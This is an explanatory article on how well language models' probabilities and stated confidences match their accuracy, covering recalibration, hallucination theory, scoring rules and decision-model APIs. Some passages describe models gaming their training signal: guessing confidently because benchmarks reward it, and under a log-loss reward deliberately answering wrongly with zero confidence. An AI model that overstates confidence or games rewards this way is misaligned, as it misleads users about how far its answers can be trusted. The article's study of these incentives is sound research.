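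They then replaced the reasoning for a question with reasoning from an unrelated question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability for the new answer was again close to 1. The final token evidently copies the conclusion of the text before it, so its probability measures how clearly that text states a conclusion and carries almost no information about whether the conclusion is true.

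A little arithmetic shows where the uncertainty goes. If r stands for a reasoning trace, the overall probability of answer a to question x is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r), summed over all traces r

Suppose that seven out of ten traces conclude A and three conclude B. The overall probability of A is about 0.7, but each trace gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 or more, because the uncertainty lies in which trace the model writes. Sampling several traces and counting their answers recovers this uncertainty, although Nakkiran and colleagues' results on mathematics show that such counts can also be miscalibrated.

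Recalibrating the answer token's probability helps somewhat. On the moderation task, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of the largest model after reinforcement learning from 10.7% to 4.1%, while Platt scaling left it unchanged. But when nearly all confidences are close to 1, a recalibration function can reach a low ECE just by lowering them all to the average accuracy, which doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that fixing the problem requires changing how the answer token itself is trained.

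### Who can see the token probabilities

All of this assumes access to the token probabilities or to many samples. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has both. Companies that sell access through an API decide which token probabilities to return, if any, and usually report them as logarithms, called log probabilities.

The API for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not return log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not. This restriction matters less than it seems to if Yaldiz and colleagues are right that the answer token's probability provides little information about uncertainty once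 a model has reasoned.

Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API, but this service ignores requests for log probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

Google opened access to log probabilities from its Gemini models, then apparently restricted it for newer ones. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Google's cloud platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a later thread by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return log probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash did. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature. These are users' reports, and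 access may have changed since.

An API that returns only the top alternatives is also a problem for label scoring, because it gives no score for a label outside that list.

Users without token probabilities can still ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. Dhar and colleagues simulated this for Phi-4-mini-instruct with 20 sampled labels per prediction, and CalibFormer handled the noise better than temperature scaling did. Small samples often miss unlikely answers. A label with a true probability of 5% is missing from 20 samples 36% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, so the log loss is infinite if that label is correct. Asking the model to write down a probability takes less compute than repeated sampling, but it produces a quite different kind of number.

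## Why a probability written by a language model can be invented

A user who can't see token probabilities can ask the model for a probability. The prompt might be "Who wrote *Middlemarch*? Give your best guess and the probability that it is correct", and the reply might be "George Eliot, 90%". Researchers call the 90% a verbalized probability. This method needs only one reply and works with any model that follows instructions.

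When a language model answers "George Eliot, 90%", it generates the percentage in the same way as the name, one token at a time. After the name, "9" might have a probability of 0.6 and "8" of 0.2, and the software picks one token. No step retrieves the probability that the model gave to "George Eliot" or counts how often similar answers were right. The network may well carry some information about its own uncertainty from one step to the next, but nothing guarantees that the digits reflect it.

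Pretraining teaches a language model only to match its training text, so it doesn't guarantee that the probabilities the model writes match how often it is right. If somebody wrote "I'm 90% sure the capital of Australia is Sydney", the model lowers its loss by predicting the 90, even though the claim is wrong. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models therefore learn how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. Post-training usually rewards only the answer, unless developers choose a reward that scores the stated probability.

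### Three different faults

When people complain that a model made up a probability, they may mean any of three things, and each needs a different remedy.

The number may be miscalibrated, which labelled cases will reveal and recalibration can often repair.

The probability a language model writes may be unrelated to its token probabilities. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, names George Eliot in five of the answers, and writes 90% every time. The 90% doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty, even if the test questions happen to be easy enough that answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time. A written probability can also match the token probability when both are far too high.

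The number may also be a fabricated fact. If a reply about an illness says "90% of patients recover within a week" and no study found this, the 90% is a false claim about patients. Recalibration can't fix it, so the reader has to look for the source. Sometimes it is unclear which kind of number the model has given. If a user asks how likely a borrower is to default and the model writes 7%, the user can't tell from the text alone whether this is an estimate for that borrower or a half-remembered statistic about borrowers in general.

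*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating written and token probabilities as interchangeable, since either can be well calibrated when the other is not. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on the same questions and found that the average written confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, was right in only 16% of cases. Its token probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.50, and its written ones were worse, at 0.78. The worst failures came when the model spread its probability over several first tokens, a sign of real uncertainty, and still wrote a high number. These are extreme figures from hard tasks, and most of the studies below found smaller errors. Some replies also contained no readable number, a problem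 that a calibration score misses if researchers drop those replies.

### A handful of round numbers

The probabilities that language models write take few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) prompted Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative and give its confidence as a percentage. The model used only eight values across the whole dataset: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. It gave 95% for more than half of its answers. On three other datasets it used 11 or 12 values, and results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar, with or without reasoning.

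A forecaster who uses only eight values can still be perfectly calibrated, and many weather forecasters round to the nearest ten per cent. But using so few values weakens discrimination, because easy and difficult cases get the same value. Suppose a company wants a person to review the least certain labels, so that the rest are at least 98% accurate. With Qwen's written numbers, one cut-off sent 23.6% of the sentences to review and left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available cut-off sent 39.7% to review, because about 140 sentences shared the same value and the company would have to review all of them or none.

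Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They pooled cases from 11 two-class datasets and asked three models to write probabilities. Claude 3 Sonnet used 16 different values, Amazon's Nova Pro used 23, and a Qwen model trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1 used 21. Most of these numbers ended in 0 or 5. They suspect that the models learned this from people, who prefer round numbers. The Qwen model's token probabilities for the answer, by contrast, had 41,671 different values.

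Asking for a scale from 0 to 100, or showing the model 20 examples of precise scores, hardly changed the number of different values it gave. More detailed instructions raised that number for the Qwen model from 28 to 89 and then 179, but Beyazit and colleagues found that its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.75 and then 0.66. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect discrimination. In this experiment, the scores became less informative as they became more precise, even though a written 87.3% may look more considered than 85%.

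Sparse confidence values can also mislead researchers who compare methods. A common measure is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected. Joining the few available points with straight lines makes the curve pass through combinations of accuracy and rejection that no cut-off can produce. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of getting confidence scores from Qwen3-32B. Taking four answers and counting votes ranked first with straight lines, at 0.808, but last with steps, at 0.683. The ranking with steps is the reliable one, because a user can only choose cut-offs that exist.

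### Weighting the digits

When the model writes "95", the software has discarded the other digits it might have picked. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover this information by replacing each digit with its average under the model's token probabilities:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9 in both sums. Suppose the model gives the tens digit a probability of 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 6, and the units digit 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The first sum is 63 + 16 + 6 = 85 and the second is 4, so the confidence is 89% where the text has 95%. Another case might also read "95" but put more probability on a tens digit of 7, and it would then get a lower number.

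The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't, since a model may prefer "95" and "80" to "90" and "85". An API normally returns alternatives for the second digit only for the first digit the model actually wrote. The approximation still seems reasonable because the tens digit matters much more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids the issue by using only the first digit after the decimal point and counting a 9 as 0.95, an 8 as 0.85 and so on, which limits confidence to between 0.05 and 0.95.

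On the film reviews, the weighted digits had 630 different values instead of eight, and a reviewer could reach 98% accuracy by checking 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%. The following averages for Qwen3-32B cover all four datasets. AUROC here is the probability that a correct label gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
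|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Written number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Written number, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Written numbers for the two likeliest labels | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Share of votes in four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Average written number in four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |

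Weighting the digits made the values much finer and improved the ranking a little, but it didn't change ECE. An overconfident model's digit probabilities are overconfident too. Random numbers had a lower ECE than the written ones, although they carry no information about which labels are right, so this is another case where ECE would be a poor basis for choosing a method. The weighting also requires token probabilities, which many users who resort to written numbers don't have.

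### Written against token probabilities

Studies disagree about whether the probabilities a language model writes are better calibrated than those computed from its outputs. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues proposed asking chat models for their confidence directly, and found the written numbers better calibrated than probabilities estimated from the models' output distributions. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues reported that written confidence was usually too high, mostly falling between 80% and 100% in multiples of five, and that agreement among repeated answers was more reliable. Shiyu Ni and colleagues found that same year that token probabilities were better than written ones for less common questions.

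Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that such results depend heavily on how one computes the token probability. They gave five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, for 20 model-dataset combinations, and asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its written probability and its grade fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they computed its token probability (the geometric mean over the answer's tokens). The answer followed the bare question in one version and, in another, the full prompt that had produced it, including the request for a probability.

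| Score | Average value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Written probability | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

After the bare question, the token probabilities averaged 15% and were mostly too low. After the original prompt, the same answers averaged 73%, which was too high in all 20 combinations. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a reply that begins directly with the name is improbable whether or not the name is right. Kim and Kang also found that most of the change appeared once the prompt asked for just a short guess, even if it didn't ask for a probability, which fits this explanation.

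The two readings have almost the same average ECE, but individual combinations differ widely. Switching readings changed the ECE gap between written and token probabilities by 0.287 on average, about as much as the gap itself (0.304), and changed which method was better in 8 of the 20 combinations. By AUROC, the written numbers look better than the token probabilities after the bare question and worse than those after the original prompt. A strict grading rule also shifts the comparison, because ECE depends on how many answers count as right.

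*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for written confidence in four models and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. But the researchers had already applied temperature scaling to the token probabilities. When they recalibrated the written confidence with isotonic regression, its ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. A fair comparison would treat both the same way and also check discrimination.

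I would not expect one general winner to emerge from this dispute.

 

In the table for Qwen3-32B above, written numbers did better than token probabilities on both measures, but in Kim and Kang's small models token probabilities did better under the original prompt. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before they answer. Reasoning could well change the result, because Yaldiz and colleagues found answer-token probabilities close to 1 after almost any reasoning. Anyone choosing between the two methods has to compare them under the prompt the finished system will use.

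Kim and Kang also tested what affects the written probability by inserting an answer of their choice and having the model write only the probability. The models gave a correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same probability in 46% of the pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher one in 22%. Replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with the dataset's preferred form raised the probability by 11 points, about twice the gap between correct and wrong answers. The models did give low probabilities to absurd answers, such as the answer to a different question, which averaged 18%. So the written probabilities depended much more on whether an answer looked suitable than on whether it was true.

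### Repeated sampling and other black-box estimates

Users of a closed model that doesn't provide token probabilities can instead ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary, or collect labelled questions and use them to learn when the model tends to be right.

In August 2026, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem compared these options in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*. They obtained the written number by asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct. For repeated sampling, they generated 21 answers per question and computed three measures of how much the meanings varied. They also trained a small classifier, either a logistic regression or a random forest, to predict whether an answer was right. Its inputs were the sampling measures and the language model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a labelled collection.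 These are the results for GPT-4.1, where "rescaled" means the written number after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | AUROC: written | AUROC: sampling | AUROC: classifier | ECE: written | ECE: rescaled | ECE: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
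| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

On the two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and SciQ, a single written probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than 21 samples did. With only four or five options, a model can easily pick the same wrong one every time, and sampling can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently. Sampling was much better on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. When a model hasn't learned a date, it tends to give a different one on each run, so disagreement among the samples is a sign that it is guessing.

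The sampling measures aren't probabilities, so they have no ECE in the table. The classifier turns them into probabilities, and it had the best AUROC on all four datasets. When Mbacke and colleagues replaced the sampling measures with the written number, which needs only one answer, the classifier's AUROC on SimpleQA fell from 0.782 to 0.667 and its ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.088. The raw written number had an ECE of 0.325, so the labelled questions improved calibration even without the samples.

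### Why ordinary temperature scaling mishandles written numbers

Rescaling worked well on three of the four datasets, but it is easy to apply wrongly. Temperature scaling works on logits, and a written probability is not a logit. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows what goes wrong when someone treats it as one.

Suppose a model writes 99% for positive and 1% for negative. Softmax of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 73% and 27%, because the gap between the inputs is only 0.98. Written probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so with K classes the result can never exceed

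e / (K − 1 + e)

which is 73% for two classes and 4.4% for 60. The fitted temperature must then undo this flattening. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the written numbers were overconfident and should have needed a temperature above 1, but the fitted temperature was 0.31. At that temperature, a stated 99% becomes 96%, while a stated 60% rises to 66%. The procedure has made one number less extreme and the other more extreme, which proper temperature scaling never does.

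The remedy is to take the logarithm of each written probability and use the results as logits. Softmax then returns the original probabilities at a temperature of 1, and higher temperatures soften them. Models often write 0% for some classes, and since zero has no finite logarithm, one has to replace these zeros with a small positive number. With this method, Wang and colleagues reduced the ECE of the open model Mixtral on a six-emotion task from 16.9% to 4.9%. For Claude 3 Sonnet on the same task, ECE fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, but log loss worsened from 2.11 to 2.30.

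Even correct temperature scaling can't move a stated 90% below 50%, however high the temperature. This matters for hard questions. If a model writes 90% for answers that are right a third of the time, temperature scaling can only lower that number to about 50%. This may explain the remaining error of 0.183 on SimpleQA. Platt scaling doesn't have this limit because it can also shift the numbers down. But no recalibration function can separate two answers that both have a written 95%. With eight distinct values, recalibration can only replace each value with another.

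### Why a calibrated base model still produces falsehoods

A model whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated can still fabricate facts, so fabrication needs a separate explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

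A model with no information about somebody's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, but the software has to pick one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees only that date, stated confidently, and not the probabilities that expressed the uncertainty.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how often this should happen. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what somebody had for lunch, which follow no rule that a model could learn. It uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates the chance that the next item in a series will be new as the share of items seen exactly once so far. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about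 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data.

A calibrated model has to assign about 20% of its probability to such new statements. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false, and for every true date there are 364 false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is assigned to false statements. Calibration here applies to whole pieces of information, not to tokens. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated for tokens but mostly produced gibberish.

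The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained on N examples is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the number of possible wrong answers, and δ measures a form of miscalibration. For birthdays with s = 20%, E is 364 and the second term is about half a percentage point. With a million examples, the third term is 12 points and the guaranteed error rate is under 8%. With 100 million examples, it is 18%, close to the intuitive 20%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly s, so the bound is nearly exact for large N.

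They derive this from a more general link between writing and judging. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods, and use the language model as a judge that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is now the number of plausible falsehoods. With V true statements,

share of false output ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − V/E − δ

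A model will sometimes generate each falsehood it accepts, because accepting a statement means giving it a probability above the threshold. If the model rejects true statements, it has given them too little probability. When a model is calibrated, the rejected statements together have the right total probability, so the missing probability must be on other rejected statements. Too few of those are true to hold all of it, so some of it is on false statements. A calibrated model that can't recognise true statements will therefore also write false ones, whatever its architecture.

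δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and their true total probability. Pretraining keeps δ small because, if it were large, scaling all these probabilities up or down would lower the log loss. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because real text contains many answers. The result therefore doesn't make falsehoods inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says this, since models can abstain when they are uncertain.

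### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but chatbots still invent birthdays, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this scoring. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards creates the same incentive, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that such training harms calibration.

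They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of 67%.) A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is zero at p = 0.75, so at 80% an answer earns 0.2 points on average, and at 70% it loses 0.2. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1, and with 90% it is 9.

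Suppose a test has 60 easy questions that a model gets right 95% of the time and 40 hard ones that it gets right 20% of the time. Under ordinary grading, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model scores 57 + 8 = 65 points if it answers everything and 57 if it abstains on the hard questions. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the easy questions add 57 − 9 = 48 points and the hard ones add 8 − 96 = −88. The model then scores −40 if it answers everything and 48 if it abstains on the hard questions.

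Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They also want benchmarks to state the threshold, so that one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. The model doesn't have to write a probability under this rule, and a single threshold reveals little about its confidence. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a model should answer whether its confidence is 76% or 99%. Testing the same model at several thresholds would show whether it abstains when it should.

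### Objections to this account

The theorem covers fewer kinds of error than the two papers' titles suggest. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but most publications appear many times in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala say their argument gives no statistical reason for a model to get those wrong. They suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. Rare facts also don't explain failures at simple tasks. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and found the single D. The 2025 paper attributes this kind of error to a model poorly suited to the task.

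The mathematics also simplifies what counts as an error. It treats a biography with one wrong date as just as false as an entirely invented one, and allows only a right answer, a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real replies can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. The assumption of error-free training data is less of a problem, since errors in the data would normally add to the model's own.

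The argument about grading has weaker support than the theorem. It proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading, and the survey of benchmarks shows that such grading is common, but neither measures how much hallucination in current models comes from it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and lists other causes. Reward models, which imitate human ratings during post-training, can favour confident, detailed replies whether or not they are true, and fine-tuning can make a model put too much probability on a few outputs. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not directly change either cause.

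A stated threshold also helps only if the model can tell which of its answers clear it. A model that is right 60% of the time when it seems 95% sure will answer under a 75% threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. The penalty gives its developers a reason to correct this, but the model can't learn from the instruction in the prompt how often its answers are right.

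## Language models trained to return probabilities

Training can teach a model how often its answers are right if the reward or loss depends on the model's probability as well as its answer. Some researchers score a probability that the model states in its text, and others adjust the probability it assigns to the answer token. Since September 2026, several companies have released decision models, which return probabilities instead of text.

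### A reward that includes a scoring rule

The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* takes the usual right-or-wrong reward and subtracts a penalty for badly stated confidence. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The penalty is the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

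p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is zero only when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 20% chance. Giving the likelier answer with a stated confidence of 70% yields an average reward of 0.49. Stating 100% confidence in the same answer lowers the average to 0.40, and the less likely answer yields at most 0.04 on average. Under the ordinary reward, the likelier answer averages 0.70 whatever confidence is stated, so the model learns nothing about what confidence to state.

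The Brier penalty would not work alone. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of zero and avoid any penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, left this loophole open. Log loss would partly reopen it even with the reward for correctness. The best expected reward for an answer would then be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

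This is negative whenever p is between 0 and about 65%, so on a hard question a model would do better by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, which scores 0, than by making an honest attempt. The proof extends to other proper scores only if they are bounded, as the Brier score is.

This reward still favours guessing over abstaining. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average if the model labels it as 5%, while abstaining earns zero. The user then decides which answers to discard.

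### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The proof describes the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering general knowledge, common sense, science and mathematics.

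| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

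With the right-or-wrong reward, the ECE equals the error rate and the AUROC is no better than chance, so the model must have reported near certainty almost every time. The Brier penalty removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also did slightly better than the separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the team trained to predict whether each answer was right.

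The stated confidences discriminated only moderately well. Their Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, whereas stating 62.1% for every answer would have scored 0.235. Most of the improvement over the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, which scored 0.37, therefore came from removing overconfidence. The token probabilities of the answers were poorly calibrated on HotpotQA (ECE 0.36), but their AUROC of 0.72 was slightly higher than that of the stated confidences, so recalibrating them might have worked about as well there. On the other datasets, their AUROC was only 0.60.

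An ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is a large error, even though it is less than half the error under the ordinary reward. The model's confidences were also inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. When the team sampled several answers to one question, at most one of which could be right, the confidences often added up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the totals stayed close to 100%.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a less clear advantage. ECE on mathematics tests was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the Brier penalty, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. First fine-tuning the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, intended to improve its analysis of its uncertainty, raised its AUROC to 0.78 and lowered its ECE to 0.08. But its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's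 47.8%.

Changing the reward improved calibration much more than asking for an analysis of uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, and skipping it cut the number of tokens the model wrote by more than half.

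### Adjusting the answer token

Writing out a confidence takes extra tokens on every question. Yaldiz and colleagues instead changed how reinforcement learning treats the answer token, which they had found merely copies the conclusion of the reasoning before it. The rest of the text gets the usual right-or-wrong reward, while the answer token gets a log loss. The target for that loss is 100% for the chosen option if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every option if the answer is wrong.

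They chose equal probabilities because a stronger penalty could make the chosen option less probable than the others, so that the reasoning would support one answer while the final token gave another. These are the results for their largest model, Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, adjusted token | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, adjusted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
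| CommonsenseQA | 83.8 | 82.4 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 94.4 | 95.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.8 | 88.5 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| XSTest | 86.2 | 88.7 | 13.5 | 6.4 |

ECE fell by about 3 to 8 percentage points across all three model sizes, and accuracy changed little. Supervised fine-tuning still gave better calibration on CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation, the two datasets used for training.

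The choice of targets explains part of the remaining error. Suppose the chosen option is right with probability p and there are K options. Its target is 1 when it is right and 1/K when it is wrong, so the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of

p + (1 − p)/K

With two options and p = 0.70, the token probability is 0.85, so even perfect training would leave the model overconfident. For the two moderation datasets, which have two options, the formula predicts an average gap of just under 6 points at the accuracy the model reached. The measured ECE was 7.1% and 6.4%. With two options, a user could recover p by doubling the token probability and subtracting 1.

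### Sampling from a requested distribution is a different skill

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in another sense, for a model's ability to produce random outputs with the frequencies a user asks for. If a thousand users ask for the roll of a fair die, for example, each number should appear in about a sixth of the replies. Language models are bad at this and tend to repeat a few outputs too often.

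Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution. In one version of the training, they calculated the correct probability of every next token. For example, if the request is for a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the model writes one digit at a time, the first digit should be 1 with a probability of 20%, because both 1 and 10 begin with it, and each digit from 2 to 9 should have a probability of 10%. After a 1, the model should stop half the time and write 0 half the time. In the other version, they trained the models on many numbers drawn from the distribution.

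Both versions worked about equally well. They reduced the distance between the requested and actual distributions by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 types of distribution absent from training. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

None of these results, including Baldelli and colleagues', shows that training makes a model's stated confidence in its answers more accurate. A fine-tuned model could simulate a fair die perfectly and still write 95% after answers that are right half the time. Baldelli and colleagues also distinguish between a model's ability to simulate a random process and its ability to estimate the accuracy of its answers.

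### Decision models and their questions

TypeSafe AI announced Jev on 14 September 2026. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls it the first "System One model", a type of model that makes fast decisions for other software to use. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred Maggie Appleton's suggestion, "decision model", and researchers have since adopted that name.

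A user sends Jev a text or a set of named values (the state) and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question:

- Noul, short for Bernoulli, asks whether a statement is true and returns one number between 0 and 1.
- Choice asks for one option from a list and returns the chosen option, a probability for every option and a separate confidence value.
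- Score asks for a rating on a scale whose levels the user describes, and returns the rating, the probabilities and a confidence value.

A shop could send Jev a customer's email and ask whether the customer wants a refund (Noul), which department should reply (Choice) and how urgent the message is (Score). Jev answers the questions in parallel, so extra questions add hardly any time. According to Almeida, a response takes 70 to 500 milliseconds. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

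TypeSafe AI advises users to split a complicated judgement into narrow questions and combine the answers in their own code. But Jev evaluates each question separately, so its results don't show how the answers are related. Suppose it gives 0.8 to "the customer is angry" and 0.8 to "the customer wants a refund", and both numbers are calibrated. The chance that both statements are true can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Multiplying the two gives 0.64, which is right only if the statements are independent, and they probably aren't for messages in a shop's inbox.

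OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, which entered public beta on 6 October 2026 and became generally available on 22 October, according to OpenAI's changelog. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, a general language model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, lists its uses as checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) names the three answer types as predicate, choice and score, which correspond to Jev's. The API also accepts images, and one request can contain up to 400 questions. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says it is up to ten times as fast as the same model in the ordinary API.

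Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked the API whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0. That looks reasonable, but anyone who evaluates such outputs with log loss first has to decide whether to treat 0.0 as a small number that was rounded.

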